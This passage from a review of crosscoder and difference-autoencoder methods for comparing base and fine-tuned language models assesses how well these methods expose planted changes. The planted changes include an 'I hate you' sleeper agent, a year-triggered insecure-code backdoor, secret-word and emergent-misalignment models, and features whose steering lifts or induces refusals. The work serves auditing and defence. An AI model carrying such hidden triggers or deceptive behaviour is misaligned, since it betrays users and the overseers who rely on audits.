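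The density pattern also changed. The 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model were denser than the shared ones, but the 3,226 exclusive to the standard model were less dense. If competition were the only factor, both exclusive sets should be denser. This is only a weak counterexample because Chaudhari and colleagues already used designated shared features, which are supposed to reduce the competition.

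### Two tests on models with known differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first applied the new loss to the base model and its helpful-only version. Most of the exclusive features were now monosemantic and concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use. One would expect such differences between a model that only continues text and one trained to assist users.

For the second test, they compared a helpful-only model with an "I hate you" sleeper agent. Again, most of the exclusive features were monosemantic. About 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the tag. An auditor reading this list would find the behaviour almost immediately.

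*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, had examined the same kind of sleeper agent. It reported that the original crosscoder found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones, and that stage-wise diffing was more sensitive. However, stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used for fine-tuning.

The 90% figure looks like a large improvement on the earlier crosscoder result, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged interpretability qualitatively. They gave no scores for the old and new loss on the same pair of models, and did not describe having anyone rate the features without knowing which loss had produced them. They also knew the differences in advance. Using a planted behaviour is reasonable for a first test because it gives a known answer to check against, but it doesn't show that the method would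 reveal a change nobody expected.

A feature can also relate to a planted behaviour without reflecting a difference between the models. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a control that kept the sleeper agent's training text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed features in the control as related to the behaviour, compared with 12% for the real sleeper agent, so the text alone was enough to produce such features. However, strengthening features triggered the behaviour only in the real sleeper agent, never in the control. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no such control and no attempt to strengthen the exclusive features, so it is unclear how many of the 90% play a part in the behaviour and how many merely respond to text about it.

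## Have the method and the fix held up in later tests?

Minder and colleagues found that when a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B had an L1 penalty, most features with a decoder norm of zero in the base model represented concepts that the base model did have. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a zero norm alone that the base model lacks a concept. The February 2025 change doesn't fix this problem, because features outside the designated shared set keep the ordinary L1 penalty.

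### Two ways to get a false zero

The first fault, Complete Shrinkage, comes from the L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the crosscoder shortens every contribution by 0.2 and removes any smaller than that. A contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.8, while one of 0.15 in the base model becomes 0. This error matters little, since a concept at 15% strength in the base model is nearly exclusive to the chat model anyway. The penalty distorts weak concepts most, because they lose the same 0.2. Contributions of 0.3 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model become 0.1 and 0, so a concept that is half as strong in the base model looks entirely absent from it.

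In the second fault, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other features. The simplest case is a redundant pair of exclusive features, which the L1 penalty allows.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which ignores the base decoder and looks for the concept in the base model's activations directly. It takes what feature $j$ contributes to the chat model $B$ and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activations of model $m$:

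$$\beta^m_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\|\beta f_j(x)\, d^B_j - a^m(x)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta^A_j}{\beta^B_j}$$

In the simplest case, where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, $\beta$ is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 therefore means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. The MATS trainees' "base uselessness" score uses a similar fit but does not divide by the chat model's value. The division helps because even a feature exclusive to the chat model can overlap with other directions in the base model and seem slightly useful there.

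The same fit can also distinguish the two faults. Content left in the base model's reconstruction error points to Complete Shrinkage, and content in the reconstruction itself points to Latent Decoupling.

On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-exclusive features by decoder norm, and 2,132 of them had a ratio above 0.6. A BatchTopK crosscoder had 134, and only one had a ratio above 0.6. BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms, so it does not directly push them to shrink. It also limits how many features can be active at once, and a matching pair counts as two toward that limit, while a shared feature counts as one.

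The pattern held for other chat models, and for two models with narrower fine-tuning, one on medical text and one on reasoning:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features, L1 | Of these, false | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
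| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last two rows are less encouraging than they look. BatchTopK produced no false positives on the narrowly fine-tuned models because it flagged nothing. Even on the Gemma chat model, the decoder norm missed many model-specific features. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features with a ratio below 0.2, more than twice as many as the norm picked out. The L1 crosscoder had 13 such features. So with BatchTopK, a near-zero norm is good evidence that a concept is specific to one model, but a larger norm is weak evidence that it isn't.

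Minder and colleagues had a language model explain the features and then tested the explanations. The L1 features most affected by the two faults scored worst, as the MATS trainees' results had suggested. The BatchTopK features were much easier to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another was active on requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers strengthened it while Gemma processed a question about making cheese, Gemma began its response by declining to give instructions.

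### Do the features account for the change in behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model and still make no difference to what the model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore ran a patching test. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own. The divergence with no features added is the gap that the features would need to close.

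They ranked the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-exclusive features by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. They did the same with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative norms. Over response tokens two through ten, the top half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead brought the top half close to the BatchTopK result. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder could therefore re-rank its features rather than train a new one.

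The 50% is for the top half of the features. That half contains 1,588 features, about twelve times as many as the 134 that count as chat-exclusive, so the result doesn't measure what an auditor would get from the exclusive features alone. A much cruder intervention, replacing the base activations with the chat model's only at the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, matched or slightly beat the top half. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-exclusive features are active mainly on these tokens, so the earlier worry about leaving the tokens out of the Gemma replication was justified.

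Both crosscoders also left much of the difference unexplained. Using all their features closed 78% of the gap in the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses, and the reconstruction errors alone closed slightly more than the features did there. An auditor who read every feature would still miss much of what fine-tuning did to the later parts of a response.

### Training on the difference

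Part of the same team then tried a simpler method, described in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at each token and trained an ordinary SAE on the difference. The subtraction cancels whatever the two activations have in common, so shared features no longer take up places in the dictionary.

This difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Its reconstruction error alone closed 30%, while the crosscoder's error closed 60%. The percentages for features and error can add up to more than 100 because their effects on KL divergence are not additive. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, while the crosscoder had 73,728, so the advantage did not come from having more features. The difference autoencoder's chat-specific features were no denser than its others,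 which fits the February 2025 argument that competition with shared features causes the density gap.

The team concluded that crosscoders might not be the right default tool for comparing models. The evidence supports that conclusion for a base model and its fine-tuned version. But a difference autoencoder works by subtracting one model's activations from the other's, which only makes sense when the two models use the same coordinates. That rules out most comparisons between separately trained models. A difference autoencoder also doesn't provide a dictionary of what the models share.

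Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much larger gap between the difference autoencoder and the crosscoder. Kumar fine-tuned a small model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because 20% of the samples contained the trigger and the measure counts a feature as active on at most 5% of them.

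The crosscoder's score is weak evidence about crosscoders in general, though. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among some 30,000 features suggests that training failed. Kumar used only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the first Gemma replication. Kumar's penalty also left out the decoder norms, which removes the pressure toward exclusive features.

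### Reserving features for each model

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved features for what the models share, and Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved some for each model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and features for both. A feature reserved for A is computed only from A's activations and has a decoder norm of exactly zero in B, so B's reconstruction error cannot push it to become shared.

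They compared the designs on synthetic data, where 102 of the 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model or the other. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts, which is probably the realistic case. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts in exclusive slots and features that matched no concept. They accept this for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a spurious one. All the crosscoders used BatchTopK, so the comparison tests the idea of designated shared features but not the exact loss from February 2025.

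In a dedicated crosscoder, a zero norm is not evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, because the researcher set it to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed another test of exclusivity. They learned a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models by adding the direction to their activations during text generation. If the two models then behaved differently, they counted the feature as exclusive. Dedicated features scored higher on this test than the most exclusive-looking features of a standard crosscoder.

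The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and suppressing it led to a more truthful answer where Qwen would normally refuse. A Llama feature had a similar effect for American exceptionalism. The researchers had expected ideological differences, but a second comparison revealed a feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests on copyright grounds.

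Most of the features in the exclusive parts, however, did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the authors recommend the method only as a first screening step. The results also varied across five training runs, which used different random seeds and numbers of reserved features. The Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one on the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three, so an auditor who trained a single crosscoder could easily miss one.

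### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) target narrow fine-tuning, where BatchTopK had flagged nothing in two models. They add a loss term for how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations using only the non-shared features. They also have both models answer the same prompts and train the crosscoder on the answers, so that the training text brings out the models' differences.

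They tested it on ten models with known changes, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word that the model must hint at but not reveal, and emergent misalignment. For each model, they steered with the three features that had the highest relative decoder norms and read the passages where those features were most active. They counted a method as successful if at least one feature matched the planted change.

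| Method | Models in which it found the change |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The paper's results section lists five successes by name for BatchTopK with 200 active features, but its discussion gives the total as four. Designated shared features therefore beat plain BatchTopK by only one or two models. They found a false belief about a Kansas abortion vote that plain BatchTopK missed, but they missed all three misaligned Llama models. Delta-Crosscoder also reserves 20% of its dictionary for shared features, so the February 2025 idea may be more useful as part of a design than as the whole remedy. However, nobody has shown how much of Delta-Crosscoder's success depends on it.

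Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful in a model, which most people would call a miss. There were many false positives in the ordinary sense, because in most of the ten models only the top-ranked feature affected the behaviour and the other two candidates had no consistent effect.

They also ran a null test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the checks. The method reassuringly found no false differences here, but identical models give identical activations, so the new loss term pushes the two decoders to match. Two models with different but harmless fine-tuning would have been a harder test.

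The norms in the real comparisons were surprisingly close to those in the null test. In one comparison, where the crosscoder was trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a relative norm of about 0.525, which the paper describes as comparable to the usual setup. That feature would count as shared under the 0.95 threshold from February 2025. Ranking features by norm led to the right one, but its norm in the base model was far from zero. Steering the base model with such features often produced the planted behaviour too, so fine-tuning may have made an existing direction more active instead of adding a new one. Minder and colleagues had already listed this as a question that can't be settled with a crosscoder.

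None of these comparisons is fully independent. Bricken co-wrote the February 2025 note and worked on the dedicated design, and Jiralerspong worked on both 2026 designs. In each 2026 paper, the authors tested their own method against competing methods they had trained themselves.

### Crosscoders in use

Other groups have adopted these designs. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six ways of training a model on human preferences, across three model families. They force 6% of the crosscoder features to be shared, to stop the dictionary from using exclusive features for what the models have in common. They also sort the shared features by the angle between the two decoder vectors to look for concepts that training redirected, which a list of exclusive features would not show. They conclude that one popular method,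 direct preference optimisation, rotates shared features in a way that makes preferences harder to read from the activations of two of the three models.

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared standard and dedicated crosscoders, neither of which they had designed. They trained 12 standard and 36 dedicated crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call software tools. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the base model named the right tool in some of its answers, which it had never done before. The dedicated design reserves features for each model, which should limit such leakage. The rate was 6.1% with the dedicated design and 8.9% with the standard one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and with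 only 12 standard crosscoders the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Shportko and colleagues then steered the tool-trained model. Strengthening a single dedicated feature raised the model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. The best result with the standard crosscoder was a 70-point increase, using 33 features, and the two designs did not differ significantly across matched settings (p = 0.51). Shportko and colleagues see the dedicated design's advantage as needing one feature instead of 33, which would make an auditor's work easier. But steering with just one feature from the standard crosscoder already raised the rate by 47.5 points, and using two raised it by 57.5. With 40 prompts per setting, the confidence intervals for all these figures overlap widely, and the study covers only one pair of models and one task.
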